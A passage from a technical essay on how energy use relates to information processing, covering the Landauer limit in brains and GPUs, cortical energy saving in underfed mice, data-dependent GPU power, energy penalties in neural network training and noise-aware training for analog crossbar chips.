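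One recent estimate differs from all of these. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (2026) puts the brain's Landauer limit at 2.37 watts and its actual use for computing and communication at about 3 watts, 1.26 times as much. It gets this result by treating each new stretch of a neuron's voltage as erasing the previous one. At the Landauer limit, 2.37 watts would erase about 8 × 10²⁰ bits per second, roughly 6 billion times the information that Levy and Calvert's rate implies for the cortex. The paper describes its limit as a rough reference based on a maximum estimate, so the result is weak evidence that the brain is nearly ideal. The result still shows how much the gap between the limit and actual use depends on which physical changes count as erasing information.

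By the more usual accounting, the brain and a graphics processor are a similar distance from the limit. Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's 20 watts by a typical speaking rate of 200 words per minute and gets 6 joules per word. Tkachenko's figure for Llama 65B is 4 joules per token, which is about 8 joules per word at roughly two tokens per word. The comparison is crude, since the brain's 20 watts also go to seeing, breathing and balancing, but it is enough to show that the size of the gap can't distinguish the two.

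### What underfed mice lose

Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, tested whether a shortage of energy changes what the cortex does. Over two to three weeks, they fed adult male mice less until the animals had lost 15% of their body weight, while a control group ate freely. All the mice ate until they were full before each recording, so that any differences would reflect weeks of scarcity rather than momentary hunger.

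Padamsey and colleagues then recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see, while the mice were awake and watching a film of natural scenes. When a signal arrives at a synapse, sodium ions flow into the neuron, which uses one molecule of ATP to pump out every three ions. In the underfed mice, the currents from these synapses were 29% smaller, which implies a 29% saving in ATP. To check this, the researchers blocked ATP production and tracked the remaining supply with a fluorescent sensor. The supply fell more slowly in the underfed mice.

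The neurons still fired as often as those in the control group. Their resting voltage was 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold for firing and their electrical resistance was 22% higher, so a smaller current could make them fire, but random fluctuations could also do so more easily. Neurons in this area typically respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle, and in the underfed mice they fired in response to a 32% wider range of angles.

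This made vision less precise without otherwise impairing it. A program decoding the neurons' activity could tell an outdoor scene from a home-cage scene equally well in both groups, but in the underfed mice it was worse at telling apart similar scenes from the same place. In a swimming test, mice had to find a hidden platform by choosing between two striped patterns. Both groups learned the task and did equally well when the patterns differed by 10 degrees. At 7.5 degrees the underfed mice did worse. At 5 degrees the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the behavioural evidence rests on one comparison.

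Padamsey and colleagues also found that the hormone leptin links the cortex to the body's energy reserves. Fat cells release leptin in proportion to body fat, and leptin levels fell in the underfed mice. Ten days of leptin supplements restored the precision of their neurons.

The neurons saved energy by passing smaller currents, which is unrelated to the energy that useless memory dissipates under the theorem. They also lost information that the mice could have used to find the platform. Saving energy therefore changed the function of a system that runs millions of times above the Landauer limit, and made it a slightly worse model of its surroundings.

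The same group later repeated the protocol with female mice and found no significant change (*Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, 2024). ATP use fell by 24% in males and 12% in females, and a measure of how selectively neurons respond to angles fell by 27% in males and 13% in females. Leptin fell by 72% in males and by a non-significant 28% in females, which fits the idea that leptin triggers the change.

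But a non-significant result doesn't establish that females are unaffected. Padamsey and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few animals to compare the sexes directly, and only three of the ten measures they analysed gave reasonable support for no effect in females. The study also reused the earlier imaging data for males, so it isn't an independent replication in them.

### Energy and survival

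The mice adjusted within their own lifetimes, so the experiment doesn't show natural selection. Research on fruit flies comes closer. When flies go without food, they shut down the neural pathways that form long-term memories. Padamsey and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers switched these pathways back on, and the flies could form memories again but were more likely to die. An animal that kept its full abilities when food was short would therefore leave fewer descendants on average.

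Healthy, well-fed brains also show evidence of saving energy. Researchers on efficient coding study whether nervous systems evolved to transmit as much information as possible for the energy they use. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* (2019) describes earlier experiments by the same group on the synapses that carry signals from the eye to the thalamus, which relays them to the cortex. These synapses transmit the most information per unit of energy at their natural strength, although stronger synaptic currents would transmit more information overall.

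This is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the energy supply, because researchers choose which quantity to compare with the optimum. Still, the same trade-off appears in a model of a whole cortical area. *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission* (2024) finds that when energy is scarce, the area can adapt by weakening its synapses, which saves energy that would otherwise go towards reducing shared noise between neurons. The paper notes that the underfed mice also had weakened synapses.

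### Distance from the limit and feedback from energy

Natural selection acts on the total energy an organism uses, because the organism has to find food for all of it. If one of two similar animals needs 1% less food, it has the same advantage whether the physical minimum energy is half or a billionth of what it uses.

The size of the gap matters only for the energy saving that the theorem itself accounts for, which is at most kT ln 2 per useless bit. A cortical neuron that avoided storing one useless bit for every bit it processed would save about one part in 10⁸ of its energy. Natural selection can't reliably favour such a small improvement because, as a rule of thumb, chance outweighs any advantage much smaller than one divided by the effective population size, which for mammals is often in the tens or hundreds of thousands.

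The saving in the underfed mice was much larger. Padamsey and colleagues estimate that excitatory synaptic currents use about 57% of the energy that grey matter spends on electrical signalling, so cutting them by 29% saves about 17% of that energy.

When a system uses far more energy than the thermodynamic limit, the minimum energy set by the theorem is negligible, but other energy demands could still put pressure on the system. *Information Thermodynamics* (2024), a review of the physics of neural information processing, similarly argues that the brain's energy constraints shouldn't be ignored just because it is more efficient than computers.

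What a digital computer lacks is a route from the energy it uses to what it keeps. Organisms have at least two. Over generations, those that waste food leave fewer offspring, and within a lifetime, hormones such as leptin adjust neurons to the energy available. Gradient descent on an ordinary loss has neither. Distance from the limit and feedback from energy are separate properties, and all four combinations are possible:

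| | Energy use affects what is kept | Energy use doesn't affect what is kept |
|---|---|---|
| **Near the limit** | A ribosome | A hypothetical digital chip at the Landauer limit |
| **Far above the limit** | The cortex | A graphics processor running gradient descent on an ordinary loss |

Researchers can also deliberately make energy use affect training, as Ali and colleagues did in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* (2022), which Djordjevic cites. The section "Whether energy use feeds back into training" covers this and less deliberate ways it could happen.

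### Molecules near the limit

Someone who thinks the theorem shapes living things could reply that molecular machines are a better place to look than the cortex. They run much closer to the limit, so the energy they use on useless memory could be a noticeable part of their total.

A ribosome reads its template three letters at a time. There are 64 possible triplets, so it can hold at most ln 64, or 4.2 nats, of information about the current one. If none of that information helped predict the next triplet, and the ribosome wasted the corresponding work, it would lose 4.2 kT of the 77 kT it uses at each step, or about 5%. Bacterial populations are so large that selection can act on much smaller differences.

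But a ribosome isn't a good example of the theorem, because it has to read the current triplet to choose the right amino acid, whether or not that triplet predicts the next one. Sensors are better candidates. A swimming bacterium tracks a changing concentration of food, and its current reading is useful mainly because it helps predict the concentration ahead. *Dialog between artificial intelligence & natural intelligence* mentions that this kind of sensing uses little more energy than the Landauer limit.

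If so, selection for lower energy use could favour sensors that discard useless information, as Still and colleagues suggest. But these sensors run on ATP, so the theorem's bound on total waste doesn't cover them as stated. To calculate how strong this selection pressure is, even for the molecules closest to the limit, physicists would need a version of the bound that includes the fuel.

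## Whether energy use feeds back into training

In an underfed mouse, falling leptin connects the body's energy reserves to the cortex. For heat to influence what a network learns, a computer would need a similar loop, in which the weights affect the chip's energy use and that energy use affects the next set of weights. The values of the weights do affect energy use, and on some chips the effect is surprisingly large.

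### How the numbers in a matrix change the power

A wire uses energy mainly when its bit changes, so a multiplier uses more energy when consecutive inputs differ. If it receives a new random number on every clock cycle, about half of its input bits flip each time, and each flip can cause more switching inside the multiplier.

Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, measured how data values affect the power draw of an Nvidia A100 by multiplying matrices with 16,384 rows and columns. The chip drew about 239 watts when every entry of a matrix had the same value and about 398 watts, or 67% more, when the entries were random, though the number of operations was the same. The random multiplications also ran about 4% slower, so each used about 188 joules instead of 108.

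The chip's power draw depends more on the order of the values than on the values themselves. When half of the entries were zeros, evenly scattered among random numbers, the chip drew as much power as it did with entirely random matrices. On an AMD central processor, the gap between random and constant entries was only 19%.

Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024), in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, varied the entries more systematically, using 2,048-by-2,048 matrices in four number formats. Changing only the entries changed the power by up to 38%. Matrices with many zeros, few distinct values or entries sorted by size drew less power. Combining these properties did not always save more, since putting zeros into a sorted matrix could raise the power. Selected tests on three other Nvidia chips showed similar trends, though they were weaker on the oldest chip.

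Gregersen and colleagues suspected that bit flips were the cause but had not yet confirmed this. Power tended to be lower when the numbers being multiplied had similar bits, though not in every experiment.

Both power studies used artificial matrices, and a constant matrix does not resemble a trained network. *Improving Efficiency in Neural Network Accelerator Using Operands Hamming Distance optimization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) examined two image-recognition networks after ordinary training. In every layer, close to half of the bits changed from one weight to the next in the order the chip would receive them, about the same as for random bits. A trained network therefore probably draws power near the top of the range that the power studies measured. Two trained networks of the same shape should differ much less in power than a random matrix and a constant one do, although neither power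 study measured this.

### Whether the numbers change the speed of training

In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) describe accidentally finding that the values of a model's weights seemed to affect computing speed. They were comparing two ways of passing data between processors in Olmo-core, the Allen Institute for AI's software for training language models, and one seemed to multiply matrices of the same shape faster. However, one version used random weights, while the other used whatever was left in memory. The advantage disappeared when both used the same kind of weights.

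They then timed matrix products on one Nvidia B300 chip, changing only the weights. The grouped product in the table computes eight smaller products in one call. Models that send each token to only a few of many subnetworks use this form.

| Weights | Grouped product (milliseconds) | Single large product (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, bell curve | 31.1 | 24.7 |
| Random, uniform | 31.7 | 25.8 |
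| Random sign, fixed size | 26.0 | 24.2 |
| One constant value | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| All zeros | 18.9 | 19.4 |

Zeros cut the time by 39% in the grouped product and by 21% in the single product. These are medians of five timed calls in one run, and Tao and colleagues did not record the chip's power or clock speed. They present the figures as a description of only that run.

A plausible explanation is that a chip at its power limit slows its clock, so numbers that cause less switching allow it to run faster. In a separate test by the same group, very large matrices held the chip at its power limit, and the clock fell from 1,174 to 960 megahertz while the rate of arithmetic fell by about 15%. But that test varied the shape of the matrices, not their contents. An earlier study of central processors, *DGEMM performance is data-dependent* (2019), found that on some processor models both the clock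 and multiplication sped up as the matrix entries shared more of their bits.

The idea also fits the two power studies. Bhalachandra and colleagues measured their 4% slowdown when the chip was almost at its 400-watt limit. Gregersen and colleagues chose a matrix size that did not consistently push the chip to its limit, and their running times stayed constant to within microseconds.

For training, the relevant comparison in the table is between the two kinds of fully random weights, which differ by 2% in one column and 4% in the other. So a network's weights could perhaps change the speed of its training by a few percent, but none of these studies timed a full training run with different weights.

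Such a change in speed would not alter the weights, except through the order-dependent rounding described in "How digital circuits separate logic from energy".

### Why the gradient contains nothing about heat

An ordinary network performs the same operations whatever its weights are. Multiplying two of Bhalachandra's matrices takes about 4.4 trillion multiply-accumulates whether the entries are constant or random. Running Llama 65B takes about 130 billion operations per token, both before and after training.

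The energy used by those operations still depends somewhat on the weights. Let E(w) be the energy per token for weights w, and L(w) the training loss. Gradient descent follows only the slope of L, so E does not enter the update. Suppose two small changes to the weights reduce the loss equally, and one of them would also save 10 watts. The update contains both changes in equal measure. For the saving to count, someone would have to train on L + λE, where λ sets the price of energy relative to prediction. The update would then be

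new w = w − η (∂L/∂w + λ ∂E/∂w)

The first term in the brackets is the ordinary gradient. The second requires a formula for E that the program can differentiate. A power meter wouldn't be enough, because it gives one reading for the whole chip and doesn't show how much each weight contributed. "Machines that learn by physical relaxation" explains how some physical learning devices include their own power in the rule that adjusts them.

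Training could still drift towards low-energy weights by coincidence, for example if smaller weights used less energy, because engineers often add weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. But Gregersen and colleagues found that the spread of values around zero made no significant difference to power. Moving the average away from zero did lower power for floating-point numbers, the format in which most networks train. This is probably because numbers close to 1,000, for instance, have the same sign and nearly the same leading digits, while numbers around zero do not.

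### Two versions of the same neuron

Networks that compute the same function can use different amounts of energy. In a ReLU network, each neuron sums its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights 3 and −1 and an outgoing weight of 2. If both inputs are 1, the sum is 2 and the neuron contributes 4 to the next layer.

Suppose a ReLU neuron's weighted input sum is 2 and its outgoing weight is 2, so its contribution is 4. Multiplying the incoming weights by 4 and dividing the outgoing weight by 4 makes the sum 8 and the outgoing weight 0.5, so the contribution is still 4. If the original sum is negative, the new one is too, and the neuron outputs zero in both cases. The same holds for any positive factor c, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). If the neuron has a bias, a constant added to its sum, the bias must also be multiplied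 by c. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) groups all the networks that can be reached by this rescaling into one "scale orbit", and they all compute the same function.

The stored bits are different, though. Training often uses a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the power of two and seven for the remaining digits:

| Weight | Stored bits |
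|---|---|
| 3 | 0 10000000 1000000 |
| −1 | 1 01111111 0000000 |
| 12 | 0 10000010 1000000 |
| −4 | 1 10000001 0000000 |

If a multiplier receives a weight of 3 and then −1, ten of its sixteen input bits flip. If both weights are multiplied by four, to 12 and −4, only four bits flip. The rescaled neuron could therefore use less energy, although this depends on which other weights come before and after. The example is also favourable because the binary codes for 3 and −1 differ in every exponent bit. Since Gregersen and colleagues found that spread hardly affects power, rescaling a whole matrix by one factor might save little.

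If c is a power of two, the function stays identical to the last bit unless a number becomes too large or too small for the format. Other values of c can introduce small rounding differences.

Many current language models use SwiGLU units instead of ReLU. A SwiGLU unit passes one weighted sum of the input through a curved function, then multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. Because the second sum doesn't go through a curved function, multiplying its weights by c and dividing the unit's outgoing weights by c also leaves the result unchanged.

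The order of the neurons within a layer is equally arbitrary. In an example from Li and colleagues, a chip receives four rows of two-bit weights. In the order 00, 11, 00, 11, the weights cause 24 bit flips across four columns. Swapping the middle rows gives 00, 00, 11, 11 and reduces the count to eight. The network still computes the same function as long as the next layer reads the outputs in the new order. Finding the best order amounts to the travelling salesman problem, with the number of differing bits as the distance between two rows, so Li and colleagues use a quick approximate search.

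Other papers use the same freedom to reorder. *SpikeDuet* (2026) reorders neurons on a microcontroller to minimise an objective function calibrated on the hardware. *Bit Transition Reduction by Data Transmission Ordering in NoC-based DNN Accelerator* (2025) describes sending weights across a chip in order of how many 1 bits they contain, keeping each input paired with its weight.

Ordinary training left these savings unused in the networks that Li and colleagues examined. This is consistent with heat putting no pressure on training, but it is a weak test because gradient descent moves weights in small steps. To swap two neurons, it would usually have to pass through networks that predict worse.

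If the loss included a small energy penalty with weight λ, training would first select among versions of the same function. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the prediction loss, so even a tiny λ would eventually push the network to the version that uses the least energy. Changing the function, however, does affect the prediction loss. Near the best weights, a change of size δ raises that loss by about ½hδ² and lowers the energy by about gδ, where h and g are constants. The total loss is therefore lowest at δ = λg/h. If h and g are both 1 and λ is 0.01, the function shifts by only 0.01.

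However, the choice of version can affect what the network learns afterwards. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that rescaling changes the relative speeds at which the incoming and outgoing weights learn. For example, suppose a neuron has an input of 1, an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, so its output is 6. If the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 1, a gradient descent step with η = 0.01 changes the weights to 2.98 and 1.97, and the output to 5.87. With weights of 12 and 0.5, the output also starts at 6, but the same step changes the weights to 11.995 and 0.38, and the output to 4.56.

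If an engineer rescaled a network halfway through training to save power, the network could learn a different function than it otherwise would have. Energy would have influenced what it learned, but only by changing the starting point of later training steps. Those steps would not favour functions that use less energy.

### When energy is the whole loss

As λ grows, the penalty changes the function more. Ali and colleagues tested the extreme case in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, using simulated energy as the entire loss.

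Each network saw ten handwritten digits in ascending order, starting from a random digit and wrapping around from nine to zero. It had 784 units, one for each pixel. A unit's total input was the brightness of its pixel plus the signals it received from the other units, and its output was that total if positive and zero otherwise. The loss was the average absolute value of the units' total inputs. Training could adjust the connections between units but not the connections to the pixels, so the network couldn't save energy by ignoring the image.

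If a pixel in the next image has a brightness of 0.8, the other units can bring the total to zero by sending −0.8. Sending nothing leaves a total of 0.8, and sending −1.5 leaves −0.7, which is penalized almost as much. The network therefore minimizes the penalty by predicting each pixel and canceling it.

The trained networks predicted and cancelled the incoming images, and their predictions became sharper as they saw more of the sequence. On average, about 17 units carried predictions, while about 550 responded differently when a digit appeared out of order. When Ali and colleagues disabled the prediction units, energy use no longer fell during the sequence. Disabling the same number of other units had little effect. Without the prediction units, the networks cancelled something like the median of all the images, the best choice for a network that can't tell which digit comes next.

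This result depended on which quantity the loss penalised. Ali and colleagues also trained networks to minimise only the units' outputs. A total input of −0.7 then adds nothing to the loss, because the output is zero. These networks suppressed their units broadly instead of making sharp predictions. Their units were less active, but the signals between them were so strong that the networks used more simulated energy overall.

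An energy term can change the learned function, and two ways of counting energy produced different functions. The link between saving energy and predicting is less general than the title of Ali and colleagues' paper suggests. They acknowledge that in their set-up there is little or no difference between minimising energy and predicting the input, though they did not build in the division into prediction and error units. The fixed connections to the pixels also prevented the network from ignoring its input, which would have been the easiest way to save energy. The particle in "Why useless memory costs work" can avoid wasting energy by ignoring the signal.

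The energy was also only simulated. At each step the program multiplied the units' outputs by a 784 × 784 weight matrix, which takes 614,656 multiplications whether or not the units are active. The graphics processor might have drawn slightly less power when many outputs were zero, but the training did not measure this.

### Follow-up experiments

Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, used the same loss on a harder problem. Their network received a series of small crops from photographs, simulating eye movements around a scene, along with the direction and distance of each movement. To cancel the input from the next crop, it had to predict what that crop would contain.

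The network did better than one that repeated the previous crop, and better than one trained without information about the movements. It also learned to track where it was looking in the scene, although its input gave only relative movements. A simple decoder could read the horizontal and vertical positions from the network's units with R² values of 0.91 and 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Disabling the 22 units, out of 4,096, that contributed most to this decoding raised the network's simulated energy use, while disabling 22 random units did not.

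Nortmann and colleagues also trained some networks to name the objects in a scene and others to give similar responses to crops from the same scene. Neither kind developed the position code, and both used more simulated energy. This is better evidence than the original experiment that the energy term shaped the function, because the alternatives included ordinary goals without an energy term.

Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025), in *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, trained networks of simulated spiking neurons to classify handwritten digits, with or without an energy term that penalized the voltage difference between two parts of each neuron. One part received signals from the layer below and the other from the layer above.

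With the penalty, the networks fired fewer spikes, responded differently to expected and unexpected images, and could partly reconstruct their internal representation of a digit from the expectation alone. But the test error rose from 1.83% to 2.41%, and a stronger penalty reduced accuracy further. The penalty rewards agreement between signals from above and below, so it already favours something close to prediction, as in the experiment of Ali and colleagues. "Trained networks on analog and spiking chips" covers penalties that count spikes.

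### What engineers put a price on

Engineers have more practical reasons to include penalties in training. Some of these penalties resemble energy use more closely than others, but the program can calculate each one from the logical state.

Fang, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Layer-wise Weight Selection for Power-Efficient Neural Network Acceleration*, came closest to making energy use itself a factor in training. They simulated a 64 × 64 grid of multiply-accumulate units and estimated how much energy each possible weight value used in each layer of an image network. They then restricted each layer to a small set of values while retraining the network. Allowing only the 16 lowest-energy values often damaged accuracy badly, so they began with a larger set, typically 32, and dropped the values whose removal saved the most energy for the least loss of accuracy. Their method cut the estimated energy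 by up to 58.6%, with a 2–3% drop in accuracy.

The program looks up their energy figures in a table. If the same training ran on a chip that used half as much energy, the table would not change and the network would learn the same weights. Li and colleagues similarly include a count of bit flips in training. Together with reordering, this cut the simulated energy of the arithmetic circuits by roughly a factor of three on average (they give both 2.85 and 3.6).

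Sparsity means setting many weights or outputs to zero so that the chip can skip them, or at least switch fewer transistors. A common method adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. Mixture-of-experts models skip whole subnetworks, called experts. Each layer has many experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. If a layer has 128 experts and sends each token to four, the token uses about 3% of the expert weights.

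A mixture-of-experts model runs efficiently only if its router spreads tokens evenly, so engineers add a load-balancing term to the loss. Tao and colleagues found that training can reduce this term while the actual imbalance grows. They showed this effect, which they call "Token Gerrymandering", with a worked example and one training run.

Low-precision training uses numbers with fewer bits, which take less energy to move and multiply. Olmo-core can use an eight-bit format in which blocks of numbers share a scale, while keeping a 32-bit master copy of each weight. Rounding to eight bits changes the gradients slightly, so it can change the learned function. But the rounding rule is part of the program, and its result doesn't depend on the chip's temperature.

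Other networks can vary how many layers they use for each input. Their designers can add a penalty to the loss for each layer used, for example 0.01. Running 20 more layers then adds 0.2, so training favours the extra layers only for inputs where they reduce the prediction loss by more than 0.2.

Length penalties on reasoning models work the same way. These models write out intermediate steps before answering, and engineers train them by rewarding correct answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each token subtracts 0.0001. A model that writes 2,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time scores 0.70 on average, while one that writes 500 tokens and is right 80% of the time scores 0.75. Training would favour the shorter answers even though more of them are wrong, so the penalty changes the function the model learns.

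At Tkachenko's estimate of 4 joules per token, the shorter answer saves 6,000 joules. On a chip a hundred times more efficient, it would save 60 joules, but the penalty would stay at 0.15 points until an engineer changed it.

### Budgets and power meters

Real energy use affects training when people or programs respond to it. In "The bound applied to a chip running a language model", a company that paid more for energy trained on less data. Suppose a company allows one gigawatt-hour of electricity for a training run. At 0.2 joules per token, Tkachenko's estimate for DeepSeek V3, that is enough for 18 trillion tokens. If the chips used 10% more energy per token, it would be enough for about 16 trillion, and the model would learn a somewhat different function from the smaller amount of text.

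Companies also train many candidate networks and keep the ones that perform well for their cost. This is the closest thing in machine learning to natural selection on energy use, because companies can reject whole networks for being too expensive. Selection can affect the function the chosen network computes, since a smaller network or one that writes shorter answers will respond differently. But companies compare few candidates relative to the billions of weights that gradient descent adjusts in each one.

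Many of the changes people make to save time or memory during training don't change the function the network computes. When Tao and colleagues found that adding experts slowed their training, they rewrote the software that stores and moves the weights. They also sometimes discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which in one comparison reduced peak memory use by about a quarter and training speed by about a fifth.

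The cost of energy could still push networks in a direction similar to the one in the theorem of Still and colleagues. If it leads to smaller networks, they would have less room for useless detail and may have to keep mainly what helps them predict. But this would happen because of the electricity bill, which at present has almost nothing to do with the minimum energy that useless memory requires.

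A program could also adjust training automatically in response to energy use, though engineers would have to design it to do so. It might read the chip's power meter during training and choose the batch size (the number of examples in each update) that uses the least energy. Different batch sizes lead to different weights, so energy use would influence the learned function, and the same program could produce different networks on different chips. Gregersen and colleagues saw power readings differ by up to 10 watts between supposedly identical machines.

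## Trained networks on analog and spiking chips

On a digital processor, weights affect power draw mainly through the bits that flip as one number follows another. On an analog chip, each weight is a physical property of a device, and a simple formula links that property to the device's power. Heat and noise also act directly on the device, so they can change the network's output.

Heat and learning can be linked to different degrees. A chip's energy use may depend strongly on the weights without affecting anything else. Physical noise may also limit which functions the chip runs well. Finally, energy use may influence training, and only this would put a thermodynamic selection pressure on the learned function. This rarely happens, because most analog and neuromorphic chips run networks that engineers trained on ordinary processors.

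### Multiplying with a grid of resistors

The usual analog design is the crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a small device at each crossing. The device's conductance G, the current it passes per volt, represents a weight. The chip applies each input as a voltage V on a horizontal wire. By Ohm's law, each device passes a current of GV, and the currents that reach the same vertical wire add up to a weighted sum of the inputs. A converter at the end of the vertical wire turns the total current into a digital number.

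The weights stay in the grid, so the chip spends no energy fetching them from memory. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) cites studies that project such chips to be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as an Nvidia A100 for models that fit on them.

While the voltage is on, each device dissipates GV² of power as heat, so a larger conductance uses more power regardless of the value the device stored before.

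### One function at two power levels

Conductance can't be negative, so a crossbar usually represents each weight with two devices and subtracts one device's current from the other's. Only the difference between the two conductances affects the result. For example, a pair at 1 and 2 millisiemens (thousandths of an ampere per volt) has the same effect as a pair at 3 and 4 (Joksas, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *Nonideality-Aware Training for Accurate and Robust Low-Power Memristive Neural Networks*).

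Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and a conductance difference of 10 microsiemens stands for a weight of 1. The devices can take any conductance from 10 to 50 microsiemens. The table shows two ways to program the layer.

| Connection | Weight | Low setting (microsiemens) | High setting (microsiemens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 2 | 30 and 10 | 40 and 20 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | −1 | 10 and 20 | 20 and 30 |
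| Input 1 to output 2 | −3 | 10 and 40 | 20 and 50 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 1 | 20 and 10 | 30 and 20 |

If input 1 is 0.2 volts and input 2 is 0.1 volts, both settings give a first output current of 20 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.1 = 3 microamperes and a second of −30 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = −5 microamperes.

The two settings implement the same function, as with the rescaled neuron in "Whether energy use feeds back into training", but they use different amounts of power. In the low setting, the devices on input 1 have a total conductance of 90 microsiemens and those on input 2 have 60, so the layer uses 90 × 0.04 + 60 × 0.01 = 4.2 microwatts. In the high setting, the totals are 130 and 100, and the layer uses 6.2 microwatts, or 48% more.

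Joksas and colleagues assume that each reading takes 50 nanoseconds. At that speed, the low setting uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per multiply-accumulate, half the lowest figure for digital logic but still 18 million times the Landauer limit. The converters and amplifiers use additional energy.

*Spiking Neural Networks for Inference and Learning* (2019) points out that a designer needs a rule for choosing among the pairs, because any two equal conductances give a weight of zero, and suggests the power used in reading as one possible rule. Joksas and colleagues made the choice part of training by training a separate number for each device and adding a penalty proportional to the sum of those numbers. In simulations of a network that classifies handwritten digits, the penalty cut the crossbars' power by more than half, and the typical error fell from 4.3% to 4.1%.

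In the example above, such a penalty would first lower both conductances of each pair together, without changing the function. Once one device of a pair reached its minimum, saving more would require shrinking the weight itself, which would change the function. As with the penalties in "Whether energy use feeds back into training", the program computes this one from stored numbers, so the chip's actual power doesn't affect the penalty.

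### Noise, drift and coarse readings

Unlike a digital gate, a crossbar can't restore a slightly wrong value, because every conductance in its range is a valid weight. Karfakis and Gupta describe four main sources of error:

- Programming noise leaves a device at a slightly different conductance from the one the engineer wanted.
- Read noise makes the current vary from one reading to the next.
- Drift changes the conductance over hours and days.
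- The converters have few levels, because precise ones take a lot of space and energy. A 6-bit converter can output only 64 different values.

Temperature can also affect a chip's output. The formula that Joksas and colleagues fitted to their devices includes the absolute temperature, so the same voltages would produce different currents in a warmer chip. Premise 4 fails for such a chip, because someone who knew the programmed weights and the inputs could predict the output better if they also knew the temperature.

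Accuracy can drop severely. Karfakis and Gupta simulated crossbars made of resistive memory, in which a voltage pulse changes a device's conductance by moving atoms inside it. The simulation included 6-bit converters and a day of drift. The image classifier ViT-B/16 fell from 84.5% accuracy to 37.4%. Phi-4, a Microsoft language model with 14 billion weights, fell from 74.4% to 27.0% on a set of multiple-choice tests.

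They then recovered most of the loss without any training by rewriting each layer to compute the same function in a form less sensitive to error. Suppose a converter with 16 levels must cover four outputs of 8, 0, 0 and 0. Its range must run from −8 to 8, so the steps are about 1. If the crossbar instead stores a mixture of the weights that spreads the outputs evenly, each output has a magnitude of 4, and the range and steps can be half as large. Digital logic then reverses the mixing. Spreading the weights in the same way stops a few large ones from squeezing the others into a small part of the conductance range.

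When the researchers used this method and also subtracted the average input, then added its effect back digitally, ViT-B/16 returned to 82.9% and Phi-4 to 72.2%. Vision models programmed once and read for five days lost at most 1.7 percentage points. These results are all from simulation, but they show that much of the apparent limit on which functions a network can compute is a limit on particular implementations. Noise first selects among implementations of the same function, as a small energy penalty does.

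Small language models recovered less fully. Llama-3.2-1B, with about a billion weights, rose only from 36.4% to 42.8% in a separate comparison, while training it to tolerate noise had brought it to 45.5%.

### Training with simulated noise

Engineers have trained networks this way for years. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* is an early example that uses phase-change memory, in which heat pulses set the conductance by making part of a material glassy or crystalline. *Optimised weight programming for analogue memory-based deep neural networks* describes adding fresh random noise to the weights for each batch of training examples. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023) tested a similar approach on many types of network in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*.

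The computer that does this training is digital. It disturbs the weights at random, calculates the loss with the disturbed weights, and updates the undisturbed ones. Over many batches, it minimises the average loss under noise. For one weight w and small noise with standard deviation σ, this average is approximately

L(w) + ½σ² × (curvature of L at w)

The second term favours weights around which the loss is flat. Suppose a network could settle on a weight with a loss of 0.10 and a curvature of 40, or on one with a loss of 0.12 and a curvature of 4. Ordinary training favours the first, which has the lower loss. With σ = 0.05, the average losses are 0.150 and 0.125, so training with noise favours the second, which can give the network a different function. With σ = 0.01, the noise adds only 0.002 to the first weight's loss, so the first remains the better choice.

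Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ABNAT*, measured how much accuracy this training keeps. They used ViT-Tiny, a small image classifier, on pictures from 100 categories and simulated crossbar noise at four strengths. The last column shows results with an added term that trains the noisy network to match the attention patterns of a noise-free copy, meaning how much that copy draws on each part of the image.

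| Noise level | Original network | Trained with noise | Trained with noise and attention matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86.3% | 85.0% | 87.2% |
| 0.10 | 64.3% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 0.15 | 10.1% | 71.5% | 77.0% |
| 0.20 | 2.1% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

Noise training made the network slightly worse at the lowest noise level, but at 0.15 the network kept most of its accuracy, while the original was nearly useless. Yao and colleagues also found that networks trained only to give the right answers under noise often had very different attention patterns from the noise-free network, which is direct evidence that the training changed how the network computes its answers. Adding the attention term brought the network closer to the original function and raised accuracy at every noise level.

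In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) adapted two small language models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, in this way. They report performance comparable to digital versions with 4-bit weights, despite the analog noise. The adapted models also worked on low-precision digital hardware, so they had learned a general tolerance of error. When Karfakis and Gupta reproduced the setting, the original Phi-3-mini scored 72.9%, the adapted one scored 79.7%, and the rewritten one scored 78.4% without any training.

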